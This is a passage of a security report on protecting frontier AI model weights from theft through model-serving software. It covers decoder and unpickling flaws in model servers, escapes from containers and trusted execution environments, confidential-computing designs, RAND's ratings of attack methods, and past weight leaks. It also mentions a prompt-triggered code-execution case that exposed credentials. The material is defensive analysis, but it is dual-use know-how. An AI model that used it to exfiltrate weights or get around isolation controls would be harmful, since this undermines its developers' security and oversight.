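After the Stagefright flaws of 2015, WhatsApp's engineers adapted a C++ library to check MP4 files for malformed structures that might trigger flaws in a phone's own decoder. They later wrote a Rust version alongside the original and tested whether the two behaved the same way (Meta, 2026). The Rust version replaced 160,000 lines of C++ with 90,000 lines, ran faster and used less memory. The main difficulties were a larger program file and supporting Rust on every platform that WhatsApp runs on. An AI laboratory would have less trouble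 with either, because it controls its own servers.

However, WhatsApp's library only checks files, which other software still decodes, and Meta acknowledges that format checks "will not stop every attack". Meta does not report how many attacks the library has blocked, or how many flaws there were before and after the change. Its account is good evidence that a company can replace media code at this scale, but not of how much safer the result is. A laboratory could put a similar check in front of FFmpeg to reject malformed files and unexpected formats.

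The Android results carry over only partly to GPU servers. Google wrote new code in safer languages, but the mistake in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder dated from 2003. A laboratory would have to replace old decoders, at least for the formats it accepts, as Chromium's developers have done for PNG images. GPU drivers and the mathematics libraries that PyTorch uses would be harder to replace, because laboratories normally get them from the GPU's maker.

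### Smaller feature sets

Four of the ten model server entries in the earlier table required an optional or experimental feature. An SGLang server that handled only text was safe from two flaws rated 9.8, and a vLLM server without a video model was safe from the video flaw. These cases are direct evidence from model servers for leaving unused features off. The other practices mostly lack such evidence, although here it covers only the flaws that researchers have found.

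According to NVIDIA's *Additional Media Decoders*, Dynamo comes with a "deliberately small media stack", partly to limit the formats it accepts. Its copy of FFmpeg is built only for VP8 and VP9 video, so it should not contain the JPEG 2000 decoder that made vLLM's video flaw possible.

Supporting fewer formats means that some customers' files no longer work. Dynamo's standard software, for example, cannot decode AAC, a very common audio format. It decodes H.264 and H.265 video with dedicated circuits on the GPU, which avoids FFmpeg but brings the customer's file to the machine that holds the weights. An operator who wants more formats can add them with one command, which installs a package containing its own copy of FFmpeg. NVIDIA's scan of the original software did not cover that copy.

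Model servers also have commands that customers never need. vLLM's API key protects only some of these commands. Anyone who can reach the server directly may be able to pause it without a key, and the commands for updating the model's weights don't require one either. So an attacker could sabotage an exposed server without finding a flaw in it.

vLLM's maintainers advise operators to put a reverse proxy in front of the server, which is a gateway that forwards only approved types of request. They also recommend listing the websites from which the server may fetch media and turning off redirects, which could lead it elsewhere. The server has default limits of 256 megabytes per download, about 179 million pixels per image and ten minutes of audio. These measures are cheap and would have helped against several of the flaws that fetched internal addresses or exhausted memory. They don't help when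 the flaw is in an approved feature. The customer with the circuit board has to be able to upload a photograph, so an attacker can upload one too.

### Decoding in a sandbox, away from the weights

A sandbox limits what an intruder can do after taking over a decoder. Phones and browsers have used sandboxes for years. After the Stagefright vulnerabilities, Google split Android's media service into several processes with fewer permissions. Chromium's developers follow a "Rule of 2", which lets code do at most two of three risky things: handle untrusted input, use a memory-unsafe language, and run with high privileges. Under this rule, a C decoder that opens untrusted files must run in a sandbox.

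Sandboxing can fail when a process outside the sandbox decodes the input. In 2020, Apple introduced BlastDoor, a sandbox for the code that reads incoming iMessages. In 2021, the spyware company NSO Group still took over iPhones with a malicious file, because a process outside BlastDoor decoded it. Apple later moved that decoding into BlastDoor. A laboratory could make the same mistake if, for example, the program that makes thumbnails or scans uploads for forbidden content opened the file before the sandboxed decoder did.

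In some ways servers are easier to protect than phones. A decoder on a server only needs to read a file and return pixels or sound samples, so its operator can deny it almost everything else, including internet access and other customers' stored files. It can also run on a machine that holds neither weights nor valuable credentials. Starting a fresh sandbox for each file would prevent an intruder from staying there until the next customer's upload arrives, but it would add some delay.

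This arrangement would have limited the harm from vLLM's video flaw without fixing it. It would also have confined the effects of the memory exhaustion flaws to the decoder, so a malicious image would not have brought down a GPU server.

Some software already supports part of the separation. Besides its separate image worker, Dynamo has an optional mode that decodes images and some videos in its front end, a Rust program that runs on ordinary processors. The front end then passes the pixels to the machine with the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Parallel Media Decoding* describes this mode as a way to speed up the service and doesn't mention security. A company might therefore adopt it for speed and get a security benefit as well.

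Dynamo's front-end decoding mode is an incomplete defence. The front end is written in Rust, but by default it passes JPEG images to libjpeg-turbo, a C library, and it uses FFmpeg for video. The front end handles only VP8 and VP9 video, and no audio. Every request also arrives there, so an intruder could read other customers' prompts. A separate decoding machine behind the front end would be safer.

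Customers waiting for an answer about a video would hardly notice the delay. In NVIDIA's test on a single computer, Dynamo's default settings added about 3 milliseconds to each transfer of 12 mebibytes, roughly two full HD frames, when the two programs could not share memory. A minute of video at one frame per second, or 370 megabytes of pixels, would take another 30 milliseconds to cross a 100-gigabit network at full speed.

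### Why a container alone is a weak boundary

Many operators run each program in a container and count on it to confine an intruder. But containers share the host's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and every program's memory. An intruder who takes over the kernel can get out of any container on that machine.

Containers that use GPUs also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects them to the host's drivers. Part of this toolkit runs on the host with full privileges. In 2024, researchers at Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that could let a malicious container take over the host. The Hacker News (2025) lists the severity of this flaw as 9.0 and that of a later bypass of the patch, CVE-2025-23359, as 8.3.

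Wiz found another such flaw, CVE-2025-23266, also with a severity of 9.0. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a privileged helper on the host accepted settings from the container it was preparing. NVIDIA learned of the flaw at the Pwn2Own contest in May 2025 and announced it 59 days later, with a fix in version 1.17.8. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, CISA noted no known exploitation at the time but rated the possible technical impact "total".

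| Flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Severity | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Takeover of the host |
| CVE-2025-23359, which bypassed the earlier repair | 8.3 | Takeover of the host |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Takeover of the host |

The flaws are most dangerous for companies that run customers' containers on shared GPUs. A customer who can only send prompts and photographs to a frontier laboratory doesn't choose the container. Even an intruder who had taken over a decoder would have had to get the laboratory to start a malicious container to exploit the 2025 flaw. The toolkit's history is therefore better evidence that containers are weak in general than that these flaws threatened frontier weights.

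A container doesn't necessarily restrict network access. vLLM includes an optional demonstration tool that runs code written by the model in a container. By default, that container may be able to reach internal services and the cloud service that issues credentials.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, they need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the simulated devices it provides. Cloud companies commonly separate customers this way. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) recommend virtual machines or a hardened container system such as gVisor, which handles most of a program's operating system requests without passing them to the host's kernel.

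Virtual machines use more memory than containers, take longer to start, and require extra work to connect to GPUs. A media decoder is a good candidate for a virtual machine because it can run without a GPU. Putting the GPU worker in a virtual machine protects the weights much less, because an intruder who takes over the worker is already in the same virtual machine as the weights. Hypervisors also have flaws, and a virtual machine that holds a password for the weight storage is no safer than a container that holds the same password.

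### Authentication and encryption on internal links

Most of the model server flaws in the earlier table were in internal links. For some of these links, vLLM relies on PyTorch tools that have no authorisation, for performance reasons. vLLM's *Security Guide* still mainly recommends an isolated network, as an earlier version did.

Message authentication would let a machine reject a stranger's message even if the network failed to keep it out. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message. The receiver, which has the same key, computes the tag again and discards the message if the tags don't match. NVIDIA repaired TensorRT-LLM this way. The receiver has to check the tag before it unpickles anything. LMDeploy checked the type of each message only after unpickling it, which was too late.

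Encryption prevents someone listening on the network from reading customers' conversations, but it would not by itself have stopped the published code execution flaws. Mutual TLS addresses both problems by encrypting the connection and making each machine prove its identity. vLLM's internal links can't do this on their own, so operators have to add mutual TLS or a similar system around them. RAND expects companies to encrypt network communications by default from SL2 upwards, and an unmodified vLLM cluster would not meet that standard.

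Authenticating a short instruction takes very little computation, but encrypting the huge arrays that GPUs exchange could slow the model. A laboratory might therefore authenticate the instructions and rely on an isolated network to protect the arrays.

The main weakness of authentication is that a compromised machine still has valid keys. An intruder who took over vLLM's API server with a malicious video could send the engine core properly authenticated messages. Replacing pickle with a data-only format, as Meta and Modular did, would still help in that case. A laboratory needs both authentication and a data-only format if it wants to keep an intruder who controls one machine from taking over the others.

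This could matter to at least one frontier developer, since Oligo Security notes that SGLang's project page lists xAI, the maker of Grok, as an adopter. Oligo doesn't say which version xAI runs or whether xAI has changed the internal links. Nobody appears to have published figures on whether authenticated links reduce break-ins at companies that run model servers.

### Network segmentation and narrow credentials

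Segmentation means dividing a network so that each machine can connect only to the machines it needs. A decoding machine, for example, might accept files only from the gateway and send arrays only to the model server. Least privilege means that each program's credentials grant only the permissions its job requires.

vLLM's maintainers tell operators to block all incoming connections except those to the API server, and to open internal ports only to trusted machines. These rules would have kept outsiders away from the ShadowMQ flaws. Limits on outgoing connections would also have helped against vLLM's and LMDeploy's request forgery flaws.

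The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best evidence for combining the two practices. A limit on outside addresses blocked the agents' first attempt to get cloud credentials, but other secrets on the worker helped them reach several clusters.

Default settings can undermine least privilege. When vLLM uses Ray to run a model across several machines, it copies nearly all the main process's environment variables to the workers. Programs often keep credentials in these variables, so a cloud storage key given to one process may end up on every GPU machine. vLLM's maintainers suggest excluding such variables by name or keeping credentials in a secrets manager. They regard everything in a Ray cluster as equally trusted, so an operator should not put a media decoder in the same cluster as the GPU workers.

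The financial cost is modest, but engineers need approval for each new connection and may lose hours tracing a fault to a firewall rule, so they may make the rules too broad. Even very strict networks develop gaps. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to have no outside connection still accidentally communicated with the internet about 300 times a year. The faulty router in the Zero Energy test was a similar gap.

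### How fast a company has to patch

At SL2, RAND allows a company 21 days to install security updates on production systems, but Sysdig recorded the first attempted attack on LMDeploy after about 12.5 hours.

That attempt was unusually quick. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws in all kinds of software for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, and for another 15% it appeared within the following month. A company that always took the full 21 days would have been too late for between 23% and 39% of these flaws. RAND's seven-day limit for critical updates at SL3 would have helped, but no schedule could have covered the flaws that were attacked by the day they were published.

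The median delay in VulnCheck's data was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5 days for 2025. Rapid7 counted the time until CISA added a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, which is much more selective than VulnCheck's data. Of 61 flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoy machines, CISA had listed only 12. The flaws CISA lists are probably ones that attackers quickly found useful, so the 5-day figure may be the better guide for a severe flaw in a popular model server.

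Both figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so the true delays may be shorter. They also cover only flaws that attackers exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded about 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 added to the CVE catalogue. A laboratory that tried to install every update within hours would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks, and would risk breaking its service with untested software.

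A patching deadline makes more sense if it depends on how dangerous the flaw is. A recent CISA directive does this, allowing as little as three days when a flaw is exposed to the public, easy to exploit automatically and already in use by attackers. A laboratory should probably aim to fix a flaw within hours if it is in a decoder that any customer can reach. If no update is ready, the laboratory can turn off the affected feature, for example by not accepting one video format for a day. NVIDIA gave operators who could not update the Container Toolkit immediately the option of turning off the affected feature.

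Twenty-eight of the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted were in AI products, including LiteLLM, Ollama and Ray. By the end of June, AI tools had not produced a surge in early attacks. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, similar to 2024 and 2025. More capable models have come out since, so this may have changed.

Patching doesn't protect against zero-days, and it sometimes fails against known flaws because the first fix is incomplete, as happened with the Container Toolkit. Companies also overlook copies of the faulty software. RAND cited a finding that 11% of Java codebases were still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw, long after a fix was available.

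### Ranking the practices

In the table below, "shown in deployment" means the benefit has been observed in systems in real use, and "supported by analogy" means the evidence comes from a different kind of system or attack. "Recommended by experts only" means the reasoning is sound but nobody has published results.

| Practice | Strength of evidence | Main basis | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
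| Smaller feature sets | Shown in deployment | Model servers without certain features escaped published flaws | Operators add features back |
| Memory-safe languages | Shown in deployment, but on phones | Memory errors fell from 76% to under 20% of Android's flaws | Old decoders and GPU drivers remain |
| Fast patching | Supported by analogy | Timing of attacks on all kinds of software | Attackers strike before a patch exists |
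| Sandboxed decoding on separate machines | Supported by analogy | Long use in phones and browsers | Another program opens the file first |
| Virtual machines in place of containers alone | Supported by analogy | Cloud companies' separation of customers | Weights or passwords are inside too |
| Segmentation and least privilege | Supported by analogy | One blocked route in the Hugging Face intrusion | Network mistakes and forgotten passwords |
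| Authentication and encryption on internal links | Recommended by experts only | Advice from vLLM, Oligo Security and RAND | An intruder uses a legitimate machine's keys |

These practices are listed by strength of evidence, and a laboratory might reasonably adopt them in a different order. Authenticating internal messages is at the bottom, yet it takes little work and addresses the cause of many severe flaws. Rewriting decoders in Rust is near the top but could take years. In the meantime, moving the existing decoders to machines without weights or passwords would probably do more to protect the weights, because it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

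RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. A sandbox and a firewall on the same decoding machine might not qualify, because an intruder who escaped the sandbox and took over the operating system could switch off the firewall. If a separate network device enforced the same rules, the intruder would have to defeat that device too.

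## Confidential computing for weights in use

Confidential computing aims to keep the weights secret even from an intruder who controls the system underneath the serving software. The processor isolates a program and its data in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the host's operating system cannot read. The hardware can also prove to a remote computer which software it loaded there. A laboratory can require this proof, called attestation, before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

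### How a server gets the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the frontier laboratory Anthropic, describes a reference design that works roughly as follows.

1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service. It can then keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage.
2. Engineers build the program that will load the model and compute its measurement, a set of checksums covering the program and the system it runs on. They register the approved measurement with the key service.
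3. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result. The signed document also contains a new public key, whose private half never leaves the protected area.
4. The key service checks the signature and the measurement. If both are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it back, so nobody between the two machines can read it.
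5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the GPU, which has protections of its own.

The processor encrypts the protected area's main memory, but Jain and colleagues pointed out that on NVIDIA's GPUs the weights remain in plain text behind access controls.

The design depends heavily on the key service. If a laboratory runs it from an ordinary cloud account, someone who takes over an administrator's login could edit the policy and have the weights decrypted without attestation. The laboratory can instead run the service on its own machine or inside the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's study as effectively requiring the service to run inside the protected area at SL4 and SL5. The service must also stop accepting old releases with known flaws, because their attestations would otherwise still be valid.

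### Whom the protected area keeps out

According to *Security Model*, documentation from the Canadian AI company Cohere, a cloud operator controls the hypervisor and can normally read anything in the host's memory. With confidential computing, the operator can read only encrypted memory. The encryption also stops other software on the host, such as a monitoring tool or another customer's program, from reading the data.

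Confidential computing does not protect the weights from the model server, which has to use them. If the server runs inside the protected area, the hardware can't distinguish the server's code from code that an intruder has injected into it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that bugs in the code that reads input could let an attacker run code inside the protected area, and that a flaw in PyTorch or the Linux kernel there would also endanger the protected area.

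Suppose an attacker steals the login of an administrator at the cloud company that hosts a model. The attacker can copy the stored weights and the server's memory, but both are encrypted. They can also run their own program and request the key, but the key service rejects the request because the program's measurement doesn't match the approved one. The attacker therefore can't steal usable weights, provided that the hardware works as intended and the stolen login gives no control over the key service. They can still switch the server off, because confidential computing doesn't keep a service running.

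The hardware doesn't always work as intended. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw in AMD's protected virtual machines that researchers disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud host could use it to read protected memory and forge attestations without physical access to the machine. AMD has issued patches. A malicious host may also learn something from side channels (indirect clues such as timing). In *SNPeek*, a response to research on this problem, AMD says the techniques are known and outside what its product promises to stop.

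A malicious customer could still attack a laboratory that has moved an unmodified vLLM server, with its video decoder, into the protected area. The customer sends a video that exploits a flaw like CVE-2026-22778. The key service has already released the key, because the server was running genuine software when it started. The injected code runs in the same protected area as the decrypted weights, and the processor decrypts the memory for programs inside. Confidential computing therefore doesn't stop the attacker from reading the weights, but the attacker still has to get them out through whatever connection the protected area has to the outside and past any egress limit.

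An attack through the serving stack looks like the second case, so confidential computing does little against it unless the laboratory also changes which software runs inside the protected area.

### A small loader in place of the whole server

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the joint paper, outlines such a change. An API server decrypts each request and turns it into tokens but never receives the weights. Most of the inference server is untrusted and handles only encrypted requests. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and the request, passes them to the AI chip and returns an encrypted answer.

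The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. An intruder who took over the untrusted part could therefore send requests to the model, but could copy the weights only by exploiting a flaw in the loader or in a signed program. This design reduces the amount of code that handles weights, just as the earlier advice recommended for code that handles input.

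The design is weaker against a dishonest host. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, and Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. In the meantime, Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building.

| Arrangement | Compromised host administrator | Compromised model server |
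|---|---|---|
| No confidential computing | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Whole model server in the protected area | Stopped, unless the hardware or key service fails | Not stopped |
| Anthropic's small loader | Depends on the cloud provider's security | Stopped, unless the loader or a signed program has a flaw |

The joint paper assumes a stronger attacker than Anthropic's own design does, one who controls every machine and network outside the protected area. But it leaves out the connections between AI chips, which matter for any model too large for one chip. It also leaves out training and backups, so the system would not stop a thief who found an unencrypted copy of the weights there.

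Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the laboratory and the cloud company to be able to audit the protected program's source code, and customers too if it is open source. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program, so that an auditor can confirm that the approved measurement matches the code they read. Anthropic's post describes research rather than a finished service, so outsiders can criticise the design but have no running system to inspect.

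### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a large system of this kind, mainly to protect its users' data. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 version, which runs AI requests from iPhones and other devices on servers with Apple's own chips. A user's device encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it. Apple promises that its staff cannot see the data, even during an outage, and that the servers delete it after answering.

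Apple also limits what injected code could do. The servers have no remote command line, refuse to run unsigned code, and do the first processing of each request in a separate part of memory. The software that controls inference is written in Swift, a memory-safe language. Although Apple's promises are about user data, these measures would also help protect weights.

Apple's defence against physical attacks would protect weights less well than it protects user data. Apple accepts that a sophisticated attacker with access to a server might extract data from it. To limit the harm, Apple inspects the hardware before use and prevents anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular server, so a compromised server would expose only a small portion of requests. But a thief who wants weights would need only one server, or the small group that shares a model, regardless of whose requests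 it handles.

Outsiders can inspect much more of Apple's system than of an ordinary AI service. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, and users' devices send data only to servers whose software is in the public log. Apple also gives researchers a simulated server and offers rewards for finding flaws. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm that audited safetensors, judged the design "far better than many other existing designs". The review noted that Apple's promise to retain no data could hold only if the system was used for inference, not training.

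Apple has since extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone there. A dedicated process reads network data first, the inference software restarts often, and the keys are in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period. This arrangement comes closest to addressing a compromised model server, because it is designed for the possibility that the serving software may have flaws. However, isolating the keys protects the weights only until the server has decrypted them.

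### What it costs

The newest measurements suggest that a well-tuned service loses little speed to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid compared the same computer with confidential computing on and off in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). With a 229-billion-parameter model, inference throughput fell by about 1.5% on four B200 GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by about 10% to 13%. Their company sells confidential inference, so they have an interest in low figures, but they also report large losses for software that hasn't been adapted to confidential computing.

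One cause of those losses is the encrypted channel through which the processor sends commands to the GPU. Each command took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing and 3.45 without it. In a test with about 180 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, the step took 4% longer. Standard serving software also waited for each token to be copied back from the GPU, and fixing that removed most of the remaining loss on a single GPU.

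The other main source of overhead is encrypting the data that GPUs send one another. Software can reduce this overhead but not remove it, and it is highest while the model reads a prompt. In single runs, throughput fell by about 14% with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers. The customer with the circuit board sends a whole photograph and wants a one-line answer, so requests like theirs would probably have relatively high overhead.

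| Test | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, tuned software, four or eight GPUs | B200 | 1.5% or 3% |
| Small model, standard software, one GPU | B200 | 35% to 39% |
| Two smaller models at a fixed request rate, one GPU | H100 | 15% and 17.5% |
| Several models swapped in and out of one GPU | H100 | 31% to 41% |

The third row is based on *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which reports the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential figure. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token with confidential computing. The last row converts a result from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which found throughput 45% to 70% higher without confidential computing. The system tested had to encrypt and decrypt the weights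 each time it changed models, which a laboratory can avoid by keeping one model loaded.

None of these tests covers a model spread over several machines. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential computing currently blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so the data takes a slower route through the main processor. A frontier laboratory that processes prompts on one machine and generates answers on another would depend on those transfers, so its performance loss could be well above 3%.

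### Physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published two attacks on protected memory that require installing a device in the server. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work on Battering RAM, says its device costs less than 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building the *TEE.fail* device for under $1,000.

| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | Makers' response |
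|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Both consider it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| TEE.fail | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through them, NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Both consider it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the type in current servers.

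AMD stated its position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In an earlier notice, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD thanked the researchers behind Battering RAM without naming the attack. Intel (2025) decided not to issue a CVE for Battering RAM and pointed to an optional mode on its newer server processors for additional protection. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the later attack did not change its view that physical attacks are out of scope. It also told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a workaround, likewise concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic for now.

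Customers can't carry out either attack by sending requests, so neither makes the serving stack an easier route to the weights. The attacks matter if a laboratory rents servers in a building it doesn't control, or if an attacker can bribe a technician. They also create a problem for laboratories aiming for SL4, because RAND wants the protected area to withstand physical attacks, and the makers of these processors don't promise that.

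A laboratory can reduce the danger by keeping a list of individual processors that it knows are in secure buildings and having its key service accept only those. Chuang and colleagues suggest such a list, and Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google Cloud hardware in its system.

### Use by frontier laboratories

It is unclear whether any frontier laboratory was protecting the weights of its main models this way by late 2026. Anthropic wrote in its post that it was working on its own implementation but was "still early in this work". *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027, which implies that neither had done so when the post appeared.

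Google hosts part of Apple's system, which runs models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini family. This shows that confidential inference can work at scale on NVIDIA's GPUs, but not that Google protects Gemini's own weights in the same way.

*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the purpose of Cohere's encrypted service as keeping customers' data from Cohere and cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish the whole serving stack so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't leak data. Auditors could also look for the input-handling flaws that confidential computing doesn't protect against.

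Suppliers now sell confidential computing specifically to protect models. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced a version for frontier developers that run models on other companies' dedicated servers, according to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. A month earlier, the company OPAQUE had released an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than attestations from real chips.

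## Serving stacks compared with other routes

A laboratory could secure its serving stack completely and still lose its weights to someone who tricks an administrator, bribes an engineer or finds a forgotten backup. Premise 5 is that stealing weights through the serving stack is no harder than stealing them by these other routes. In the only systematic comparison, RAND asked experts in 2024 how likely different attackers were to succeed with each of 38 methods.

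| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind a login system |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting a flaw in machine learning software |
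| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick where staff will find it |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the victim will install |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Of the 38 methods, the closest to an attack on the serving stack is exploiting flaws in the machine learning stack, which includes drivers and training tools as well as model servers. Another close match is prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker writes a prompt that gets a model to run the attacker's code. RAND gives the example of MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn questions into Python programs. An attacker got it to expose its environment variables, which can include credentials. At a laboratory, such code may run on a different machine from the one that holds the weights.

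Other entries overlap with these two. An attacker who used a published vLLM flaw against a server nobody had updated would also be exploiting unpatched software, which has its own entry and higher scores. Tampered packages fall under the supply chain. In one of RAND's examples, someone replaced a component of PyTorch's pre-release version with a malicious package that extracted data from the computers that installed it.

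### The feasibility scores

Each score from 1 to 5 covers a 20-point range in the chance of success. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and a 5 means more than 80%. The columns below use the same five classes of attacker as the security levels.

| Method | Amateurs | Professionals | Syndicates and insiders | States, standard operations | States, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the machine learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
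| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unpatched software of any kind | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credentials left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less protected copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with machine learning components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
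| Placing a spy as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For amateurs and lone professionals, flaws in the machine learning stack are clearly less promising than phishing or unpatched software. For crime syndicates, these flaws score much higher, at 4. Ten other methods also score 4, and only two of the 38 score higher. For states' standard operations, nine methods score higher than these flaws. For states' top-priority operations, 20 of the 38 methods score 5, so the scores don't show whether attacking the serving stack is more promising than bribery or planting an employee.

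Premise 5 is therefore strictly false for every class below the top one, because there is always an easier method. But a method that ranks near the top for criminals is still realistic, so the premise holds in that weaker form.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so a score of 4 does not mean that a syndicate has a 60% to 80% chance of stealing them. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to try. Bribery may score low for amateurs partly because it is expensive and the target might report them.

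Treating the methods as alternatives is also somewhat artificial, because real attackers combine them, as RAND pointed out in its later study of know-how. An attacker might use a stolen password to get onto a private network, then exploit model servers there that unpickle messages from any sender.

### Limits of the scores

The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the most common protections, roughly SL1. For methods that target a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the victim had that defence. Frontier laboratories should be better protected, so most of the scores are probably too high for them. The methods may also rank differently for these laboratories. For example, security keys resist phishing much better than codes sent to a phone, and RAND reports that criminals could rent a phishing service that defeats ordinary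 two-step logins for $400 a month. A laboratory that issued keys to everyone would make phishing much harder, but attacks through its video decoder would be as easy as before.

The experts' uncertainty also makes the routes hard to compare. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and stolen credentials, but they also agreed that little was known about how feasible AI-specific attacks are. RAND marked all five of those attacks, along with phishing and password guessing, as likely to change very rapidly. Views on bribery and supply chains varied widely too, so the estimate for serving software is not the only uncertain one.

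The scores are also more than two years old. AI has since made it much cheaper to search for flaws. The FFmpeg search, for example, cost $1,000, which is the whole budget of an SL1 amateur. The scores of 1 for amateurs and 2 for professionals now look too low, though finding a flaw is still much easier than turning it into an attack. AI probably helps phishers too. RAND expected targeted phishing to be among the first attacks to benefit, because language models were already writing the messages. It is hard to say whether AI has helped more with phishing or with exploiting software flaws.

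### How weights have escaped

By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model whose weights had permanently leaked, and thought a second might also count. Neither leak began with a break-in at a model server.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers approved case by case. According to CyberScoop, a download link then appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. The Mistral leak, which the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024, also came through a partner with legitimate access.

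These leaks are good evidence that every extra copy is a risk, and that a recipient's staff can undo the owner's precautions. They are weaker evidence about a laboratory that sells only its model's answers, because no outside researchers hold its weights. Its nearest equivalent is the cloud companies that host its models, which have far more to lose from a leak than an individual researcher does. Two cases are also a very small sample, and it excludes any theft in which the thief kept the files private.

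### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best-documented insider. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

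A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a sentence one day short of a year. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

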